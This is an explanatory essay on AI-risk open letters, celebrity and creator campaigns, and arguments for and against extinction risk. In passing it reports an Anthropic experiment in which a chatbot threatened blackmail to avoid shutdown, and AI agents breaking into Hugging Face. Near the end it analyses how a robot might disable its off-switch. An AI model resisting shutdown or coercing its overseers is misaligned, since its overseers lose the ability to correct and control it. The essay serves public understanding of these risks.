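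This danger differs from the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe. Harari's early argument does not depend on superintelligence or on machines with goals of their own, because a chatbot that perfectly obeys a dishonest owner could still ruin public debate. Better alignment would not solve this problem, since a government could use an obedient chatbot for propaganda. It calls for other remedies, such as labels that identify chatbots as AI, which would not stop a superintelligence.

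But the two arguments overlap on control, because people in the position of Harari's cows would have lost control of their future without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and other AI researchers, gives a more careful account of how this might happen. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work, the pressure to look after people weakens, even if no machine rebels.

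Harari has also moved closer to the specialists' original worry. In October 2026, at an event with Ressa in London, he said that there was no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Parasites that steer their hosts are a counterexample, but not a reassuring one. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he did not want to stop AI altogether, because it can do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He wanted people to use the systems they have rather than race to superintelligence. His best reply to the companies' race argument came two years earlier, in Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*. He observed that the people building AI say they cannot slow down because they do not trust their human competitors, yet they expect to be able to trust the new intelligences they are creating.

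## Why did royals, clergy and political opponents sign the same AI statements?

Harari signed the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2023 and its call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. The second had a more unusual mix of signatories, including Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised the Vatican on AI. FLI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recruited similarly varied signatories for four statements in three years.

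| Text | Organiser | Demand | Well-known signers | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari | 33,705 on FLI's count |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | CAIS | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates | More than 350 at release on 30 May 2023 |
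| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | Ban superintelligence until two conditions hold | Prince Harry, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Stephen Fry, Wozniak, Richard Branson | More than 15,000 on 22 October 2025; at least 71,390 by 26 July 2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | FLI, with a coalition | 33 principles, including the same ban | Bannon, Beck, Rice, Branson, Ralph Nader, Mustafa Suleyman | 908 people and 313 organisations by 23 November 2026 |

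The signature totals count different things. Members of the public could sign the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) two open letters online, whereas FLI asks only organisations and prominent people to endorse the declaration. The total on FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* page includes 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives more than 50,000 signatures for the pause letter within two months, perhaps because that figure includes names that FLI had not yet checked.

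### From a letter to a sentence

The pause letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran to several hundred words and gave readers plenty to disagree with. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reproduced a passage describing "an out-of-control race". Within days FLI had to clarify, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. It added that these answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

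Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which was 22 words long and proposed no policy. CAIS said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement would help. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously, meaning that people know others share their view and know that the others know it too. A professor who worries in private but expects colleagues to laugh may speak up after seeing those colleagues' names on the list.

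The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign the CAIS sentence because it required nothing of them. People from quite different fields, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, could sign it too.

In 2025 FLI borrowed the short format, and even the phrase "common knowledge", but again included a demand. The signers want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it. No head of a leading AI company was among the prominent signers.

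### Two conditions and many reasons

The conditions let people sign even if they disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Those who want it eventually can expect the ban to end, and those who never want it can expect that scientists or the public will never agree. The signers' comments that Hardin (2026) collected for FLI in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* show both attitudes. Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far" and said it would create a power that people could neither understand nor control. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought building such machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the text contains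 the word "prohibition".

FLI also put the reasons for its demand in a separate preamble. It lists concerns that others have raised, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and possible extinction, and a signer need not share all of them. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, feared for human rights. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's complaint, that companies want AI to "groom our kids" and turn everyone into "slop junkies", was about products already on sale rather than superintelligence.

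FLI published no reasons from some of the most surprising signers, including Bannon, Beck, Rice, Wozniak and Branson. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported that Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. But earlier that year Bannon had told his listeners that a nail salon in Washington faced more restrictions than AI did. Wozniak, who co-founded Apple and also signed the pause letter, told the BBC in 2023 that AI would make scams harder to spot. Branson, the founder of the Virgin Group, had come to the subject through The Elders, a group of retired statesmen that he helped to set up and that Robinson later chaired. He signed the joint letter about threats to humanity's existence that The Elders and FLI published in February 2024.

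The signers endorsed a short statement that doesn't settle where its prohibition on superintelligence would begin. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but FLI's press release uses "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the preamble's.

### What the pause letter's signers believed

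Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They emailed 143 early signatories. These were the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

Only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Struckman and Kupiec do not give an exact number, but they report that a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome described in parts of the letter. Many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud or the concentration of power in a few companies. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public admission, including by people in industry, that AI was too important to leave to the market. Another signatory had not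 read the whole letter.

Almost none of the people who signed the letter expected a six-month pause. Some wanted to get regulators' attention, and others the public's. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". But all of them thought companies were developing AI too fast.

The study was coursework that had not been peer reviewed, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. They were mostly academics and technologists, so their answers are weak evidence of what Musk or Wozniak believed. But FLI had personally invited hundreds of such experts before publication, and their names gave the letter much of its credibility. Most of those who answered were not predicting a catastrophe. If specialists signed a long letter they half disagreed with, there is little reason to think that celebrities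 signed a short one because they had all reached the same conclusion.

### The friar and the Pope

Benanti teaches ethics at a pontifical university in Rome and had advised Pope Francis on AI. Transformer put his role in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer disclosed that FLI funds its publisher. Benanti's signature showed Catholics that someone close to the Pope took the subject seriously, though it did not commit the Vatican to the ban. Moore, one of Donald Trump's earliest evangelical supporters and advisers, could send a similar signal to the religious right.

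Seven months later, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter setting out church teaching, to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and capital in the industrial age. Soon after his election, Leo XIV had said he chose his name partly because AI posed a comparable challenge to human dignity and labour.

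The main image in Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) is the Tower of Babel, the biblical tower whose builders tried to reach heaven. The Pope warns that the AI race could become another Babel, concentrating power, weakening truth and turning people into data points. These worries are closer to Harari's than to Yudkowsky's.

The four texts raise both the question of whether engineers can control a superintelligence and the question of what people should want from AI. Religious signers are most useful to the coalition on the second, where technical skill gives a computer scientist no more authority than a priest has. Their signatures are weak evidence on the first, because clergy have no special knowledge of it.

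The church also has ties to the industry. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops, reports that church leaders had been meeting executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade, in talks called the Minerva Dialogues. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. His presence gave the Vatican an expert and his company some moral respectability, but it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the text.

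### Does agreement on a sentence mean anything?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the superintelligence statement did not say how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Ball had found a real gap. A government would have to decide who speaks for the scientists, how to measure public support, how to show that a system is safe before anyone has built it, and what to do about countries that refuse to join. Bannon and Rice would probably answer these questions very differently. Alexander's defence works for a first step, since people who agree on a goal have some reason to negotiate the means, but it weakens the longer nobody proposes any.

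The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) declaration of March 2026 was partly an attempt to supply them. About 90 political, religious and union figures met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans for a conference so secret that they did not know who else was coming, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The report dates the meeting to early January, but the agenda, FLI's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives 26–28 January.

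*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much more specific than the earlier statement. Its signers want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and they want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Like Harari, they reject legal personhood for AI. Other principles are vague enough for almost anyone to accept. For example, a trade unionist and a conservative could each interpret sharing prosperity "broadly" in their own way.

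Even so, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published a separate statement. The institute supported the "spirit" of the principles, but wanted workers at the centre of policy and objected to treating AI adoption as inevitable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, was untroubled and described Bannon, Beck, Nader and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders as "fighting for the same thing".

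Another objection is that these lists spread the industry's hype. FLI's pause letter cited a paper on language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. In 2023 they complained that the letter exaggerated what such systems could do and drew attention away from harm the systems were already causing. The 2025 press release had a similar fault, because it said that leading experts believed superintelligence was less than ten years away but did not mention the experts who disagreed.

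Tegmark conceded part of the hype objection. In CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, he said that "a ton of stuff" in AI was overhyped, but that AI had still advanced much faster in four years than most people predicted. The objection is also weaker against a proposed ban than against the CAIS sentence, because an investor might be excited to hear that AI could endanger humanity but would be unlikely to welcome a law against the product.

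The signatures are not independent judgments. FLI recruited the experts for the pause letter, and participants told The Verge (2026) that Tegmark invited the people who met in New Orleans. FLI also wrote the declaration's preamble, which says that a "remarkably broad coalition" has rejected the race to replace people with machines. Bengio and Russell signed all four texts. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, a former member of OpenAI's board, so he may have known more about the laboratories than most actors, but he was not an outsider who reached his view alone.

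Once a few experts have signed, more famous names therefore add almost no evidence of the danger, but they can still help politically. FLI hoped that Bannon and Beck would appeal to Trump's supporters while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI, and a Republican who wants to regulate AI can now point to them. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Branson all signed again in March 2026, which suggests that their support in October was more than a one-time favour.

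Signing a statement need not bind the signer, though. Suleyman signed the CAIS statement in May 2023 and four months later called talk of existential risk a distraction. He has since signed the declaration, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, while running Microsoft's effort to build it. He may expect Microsoft to meet the conditions for lifting the prohibition, but critics can reasonably ask why he is working on superintelligence before anyone has met them.

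### What happened afterwards

None of the major AI companies paused in 2023, and Musk was founding xAI when he signed. A year later the Future of Life Institute concluded that developers were committed above all to speed and that lawmakers would have to impose safety. The letter did get politicians' attention, as many of the interviewed signatories had hoped. Within a month, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded by calling for an international summit, though they distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist claims.

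Three years later, one of the laboratories was also discussing a pause. The novelist Robin Sloan quotes a post from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which said it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. Its own participation would depend on other developers slowing down too, and on a way to verify that they had. FLI had also wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but it had asked the laboratories to begin immediately.

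Governments took up the 22-word CAIS sentence fastest. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023. That November, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement probably helped make the language respectable, but Britain was already talking to the laboratories before it appeared, so the summit can't be credited to the statement.

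The White House was already hostile to such warnings when the 2025 statement appeared. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they were stuck in a race, which he wanted to "stigmatize" until the US government stepped in. No government has adopted the ban, though Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban in November 2026.

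After the declaration, FLI's new allies helped it most on narrower issues. Five days after the declaration's release, FLI announced that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. The declaration's signers had demanded independent oversight, "not industry self-regulation", but the White House accord of September 2026 was voluntary.

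## What have film stars and online creators done for AI laws and campaigns?

Entertainers were lobbying over AI more than a year before Prince Harry and Stephen Fry signed FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence. The entertainers' first large effort concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that Musk supported and most big AI companies opposed.

### The artists' letter

According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the bill would have let the largest developers choose their own safeguards, as long as these reduced the chance of a model causing or enabling a disaster such as a pandemic or a severe cyberattack. Developers would also have had to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) added that the bill protected whistleblowers. It covered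 any large developer doing business in California, so it would have worked almost as a national law.

On 24 September 2024, six days before Governor Gavin Newsom's deadline for signing or vetoing the bill, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and executives published a letter asking him to sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) listed Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and the songwriter Diane Warren among the other signatories. They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", and cited a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies. Like Hawking, they were openly passing on what specialists had told them.

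An anonymous source in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the letter. But the source had a reason to make the effort sound spontaneous, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was closely involved. The union had already endorsed the bill, and its president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board signed the letter. The Verge called the letter the first organised celebrity effort to pass AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's interests.

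Not all the signatories believed the warnings of catastrophe. In a video supporting the bill, the comedian Adam Conover said that much of the talk of a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Mark Hamill's message, quoted in Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, was that technology should serve people, a general principle that could support almost any AI law.

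The letter contained a political argument but no new one about AI. "We voted for you," the signatories reminded Newsom. Several of them had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

### Did the letter change anything?

Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. He cited the burden on companies, California's lead in AI and the breadth of the bill, which he said could "give the public a false sense of security", according to The Verge.

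A week before the letter, Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision depended on "who the last person on the call was". But he had also told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on developers and wanted California to keep its dominance. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The letter came late, from people who already supported Newsom, and it probably made the veto more awkward without coming close to preventing it.

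The previous week, the same actors had won two laws restricting digital copies of performers, which Newsom signed at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. Those laws built on terms the union had won from the studios in the 2023 strike, and the actors lobbying for them knew the subject from their own work. They had learned about catastrophic risk only from others, and their opponents on that issue were much richer. Some of the letter's supporters suspected that Newsom had signed the two bills with such fanfare to soften the veto of what they called "the big one".

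After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report shaped a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, that December. Neither law's campaign had an obvious equivalent of the actors' letter. Performers were more visible in New York that same month, when SAG-AFTRA helped win laws on computer-generated performers in advertisements and on digital copies of dead people.

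In Congress, too, famous performers have mostly spoken about their own voices and faces. In May 2025 the country singer Martina McBride asked senators to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of themselves. SAG-AFTRA also organised against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood*. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated. One of her concerns was a Tennessee law that protects singers from AI imitations. The moratorium would also have endangered SB 53, so concern about singers' voices helped protect laws about AI catastrophes.

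Copyright campaigners have been less successful. A Politico newsletter described a disappointing year for their efforts in California. Danny Lin, the president of the Animation Guild, told lawmakers that Los Angeles "is bleeding out in front of my very eyes".

### Joseph Gordon-Levitt

Of the letter's signatories, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who starred in *Inception* and *(500) Days of Summer*, has done the most since. He began by arguing in The Washington Post, during the 2023 strike, that AI companies should pay people whose work trains their models. He was still making that case a month after the letter, at a conference covered in Mint's *Meet Hollywood’s AI doomsayer*. In an earlier statement supporting SB 1047, he had suggested that Silicon Valley replace its motto, "Move fast and break things", with "Move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything."

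In December 2025 he helped to found the Creators Coalition on AI. Business Today's *‘Batman’ and ‘Robin’* (2026) names Cate Blanchett, Margot Robbie and the director Daniel Kwan among its signatories. Ben Affleck also signed, although he had founded a company that makes AI tools for film-makers and sold it to Netflix for $587 million. The coalition works mainly on the film, television and online video industries, collecting data on how AI affects them and offering resources and discussion.

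Gordon-Levitt has been a United Nations advocate for "human-centric digital governance" since March 2026, according to Interia's *Aktor boi się rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji*. The role involves raising awareness and carries no power to make rules. In September he spoke at a dinner for *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI. *To defeat the AI oligarchs, follow the artists* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by a novelist who had sued Anthropic for pirating her books, describes the speech. He told the audience to vote out representatives without strong positions on regulating AI "because they're probably taking money from some of the guys in this room". Her table cheered, but most of the room stared. Altman, Amodei and the other famous company heads on the list did not attend.

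Joseph Gordon-Levitt has given an unusually good answer to people who ask why anyone should care what an actor thinks about AI. "Don't listen to an actor," he told The New York Times in an interview reported in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*. He recommended Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and the work of Yoshua Bengio, and added that since he had done the reading, he could serve as a "shortcut". That accurately describes an amplifier's job, and his recommendations give listeners a way to check what he says, which few celebrities offer.

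Gordon-Levitt and Russell worry about different things. Russell's book is largely about the alignment problem. Gordon-Levitt said there was "real validity" to the fear of extinction, but he was more concerned about the decline of democracy and empathy, companies that hope to take over the whole economy, and chatbots trained "to hijack your intimacy". He called AI "algorithmically recombined, human-produced data" and said people should be concerned about those who build it, not scared of the AI itself. But whether a system was made from human data matters little if it can act on a computer network, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Gordon-Levitt's case for regulation is closer to Harari's than to Russell's, though all three would support many of the same rules.

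His wife, Tasha McCauley, joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. She left when Altman returned days later. In May 2024 she and another former director, Helen Toner, wrote in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Four months later, her husband signed a letter asking the state to oversee these companies. McCauley had also been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement.

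The marriage gives Gordon-Levitt better access to the subject than most actors have, but also a family stake in a quarrel with OpenAI, which audiences should hear about when he criticises the company. It explains less about his views than it might seem to, because he was already writing about AI and pay months before the board dismissed Altman, and because he plays down extinction, the fear most associated with effective altruism.

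### Team Human

By October 2026, film stars were no longer the most famous entertainers in the campaign. On 3 October a group called Team Human, supported by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), began asking YouTube audiences to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Diario TI (2026) names the group's founders as Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz. Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk.

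Its website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, sets out a two-part plan. Governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, as they track nuclear materials, and restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would also agree to slow down together, with a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaigners also endorse FLI's conditional ban on superintelligence. These demands go much further than the one-sentence CAIS statement of 2023.

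They point to earlier successes in controlling nuclear weapons, saving the ozone layer and eradicating smallpox. The comparisons are encouraging but loose. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no company earned money from smallpox. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because a few factories make the most advanced chips and inspectors can count them. But the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and others have built their own since.

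The creators signed for different reasons. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cited the Hugging Face attack. Lindsay Nikole, a science presenter, signed to protect the environment and also worried about critical thinking. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Of these, only the Hugging Face attack is mainly a reason to fear losing control of AI.

Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. The sum is plausible, since the 21 largest channels on its list add up to about 276 million, including 83.1 million for the engineer Mark Rober. But the number of people is smaller, because someone who follows Rober, the science channel Kurzgesagt and The Infographics Show counts three times. Rebecca Zamolo and Matt Slays, who have about 32 million subscriptions between them, are a married couple who appear in each other's videos, so their audiences probably overlap.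 Some accounts are abandoned, and many subscribers to the gaming and family channels are children, who cannot vote. As Diario TI points out, the total is also not a count of signatures, and following a creator does not mean agreeing with the petition.

Subscribers hear about the campaign only if the creator talks about it. When the Center for AI Safety announced the launch, it named Nikole, Kyle Hill and Species as participants who had published videos. Hill has 2.83 million subscribers, and Species had just over 300,000 in the spring. Others may have made videos too, but the number of people who saw one is probably far below the headline figure.

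The number of signatures would be a better measure, but CAIS did not give one in that announcement, which came five days after the launch. No public total seems to have appeared since. CAIS promised to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. Team Human also asks signers for a postal code so that it can send each signature to their own representative, who has more reason to care about 200 constituents than about a large worldwide total.

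### Paying for an audience

Team Human says that nobody paid the creators to sign. CAIS separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators have to label as sponsored, according to Diario TI. An unpaid signature is better evidence of a creator's own opinion than a sponsored video, though a creator who hopes for sponsorship later has a reason to sign now.

Campaigners pay online creators because their own channels reach few people. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The comparison leaves out what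 ControlAI paid, and a view may last only a few seconds. Still, it shows that much of a creator's value to a campaign comes from their existing audience.

FLI has also paid for this kind of work. By April it had funded 30 projects through a programme for creators, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their posts during that time to deal with AI's effects on society.

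Sponsors do not decide what creators believe. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposite view seriously. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Together, these give viewers a fairer picture than the sponsored episode alone.

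The format also affects the message. Spartz described a video he had made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the paper, and then it reached 10 million views. Viewers rewarded the most frightening item in the paper, much as newspaper readers once rewarded stories about "terminators".

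The AI industry's allies also pay influencers, apparently less openly. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote a series of largely pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One labelled advertisement named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic belongs to a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and it describes the payments only as probable, but readers can easily check that the labels are missing.

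### Jobs, faces and consent

For most people who work in entertainment, the urgent questions about AI concern work they are losing or might lose. Actors struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas. According to the A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies*, the unions' deals that year kept AI out of writers' rooms, limited the use of fully synthetic performers, and gave directors two meetings a year about AI. The directors' 2026 contract also requires production companies to tell directors in advance if they will have to use AI.

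These concerns became more pressing in February 2026, when someone used the video generator Seedance 2.0 to make a 15-second fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Geo News' *Hollywood AI nightmare* (2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA called it "blatant infringement". The union has long sought rules on consent and payment. Film crews are less famous but may have more to lose. Their union, IATSE, accepts AI as a tool as long as members do not lose jobs to it. Researchers at Duke University note that production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. AI is unlikely to explain most of that decline, because in the same period there were two strikes, streaming companies cut spending and productions moved to cheaper places.

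Performers can reasonably ask why anyone should campaign about hypothetical AI systems while existing ones are copying their faces. The best reply is that a catastrophe would be far worse and that nobody could negotiate a contract afterwards. But a union exists to protect its members' livelihoods, and its officials know far more about consent than about superintelligence. SAG-AFTRA's priorities were clear in 2024, when its lobbyists were following 18 other AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

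The union has nevertheless supported both causes, and it is among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Jason Winston George, an actor on its board, told The Verge that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine". He thought their early experience of AI had shown them how much it would change for everyone else. Losing work to AI is a different problem from losing control of it, but both give people a reason to want someone outside the companies to set limits.

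Artists who choose their own theme tend to write about machines taking over art. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and a music organisation in Oakland held a contest for songs about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes. CAIS described the winner, by Sasha Allen, as a folk song about what people lose when machines take over making art. The third-place song was about building something we can no longer control.

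## Why did some famous thinkers dismiss the risk of extinction?

While some celebrities warned that people might lose control of AI, others with equally large audiences told the public not to worry. The best-known reassurances came from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the investor Marc Andreessen. None of them is an AI researcher, so their word deserves no more trust than Hawking's did. But they gave reasons, unlike President Trump, who simply called the danger a hoax. Some of their reasons conflict, since Pinker thinks machines can reason and expects them to be safe anyway, whereas Chomsky thought chatbots were not reasoning at all.

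### Pinker on intelligence and power

Pinker made his case in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 bestseller about human progress, and in several essays. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he began with Thomas Hobbes's remark that reasoning is "but reckoning" and accepted that physical processes explain what the brain does, so he grants the first of Sam Harris's three assumptions.

Steven Pinker objects that people confuse intelligence with wanting something. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goals "are extraneous to the intelligence itself", as he put it in a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He argues that humans have both intelligence and ambition because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped both, and that an engineer can design a machine without the ambition. Pinker thinks that people who fear a machine takeover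 are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In *Enlightenment Now* he joked that women were an advanced form of intelligence that had already evolved without the urge to conquer.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Facebook's Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another.

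This argument is a good answer to fears of robots like those in films, and to Hawking's remark that slow biological evolution would leave people unable to compete. But the specialists who worry about AI also separate intelligence from goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not want power or care about people. The two sides disagree about whether a machine with an ordinary goal would end up seeking power anyway.

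### Fetching the coffee

Specialists who think an AI would seek survival and resources argue that these help with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro made this point, and Stephen Hawking repeated it on Reddit.

Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," he likes to say. In October 2019 he answered LeCun and Zador online with a small decision problem. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, assuming it can do so without penalty. The best plan is therefore to disable the switch, however small the chance of a shutdown, even if the robot has no survival instinct.

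LeCun replied that the designer could add a penalty. If disabling the switch subtracts 0.2 from the robot's score, that plan scores only 0.8 and the robot leaves the switch alone. He thought people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without such safeguards. But this works only if designers think of every harmful shortcut in advance. The robot might lock the door, or take a route where nobody can reach it. The more capable the robot is, the more likely it is to find one they missed.

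Russell prefers to make the robot unsure of what people want. In a 2016 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this as an "off-switch game". Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth minus 10, and that the owner knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value to the owner |
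|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Propose the action and leave the switch alone | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |

The robot does best by leaving the owner in charge, because the owner will stop it only when the action would do harm. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain it is right, and shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner misjudged 40 per cent of the time, the last figure would fall to 3, and the robot would do better to act without asking.

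Instrumental convergence is a tendency that depends on a machine's design. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simplified environments, the best plan for most goals keeps many options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But their theorem applies to perfect planners, and Turner has since complained that people read too much into it.

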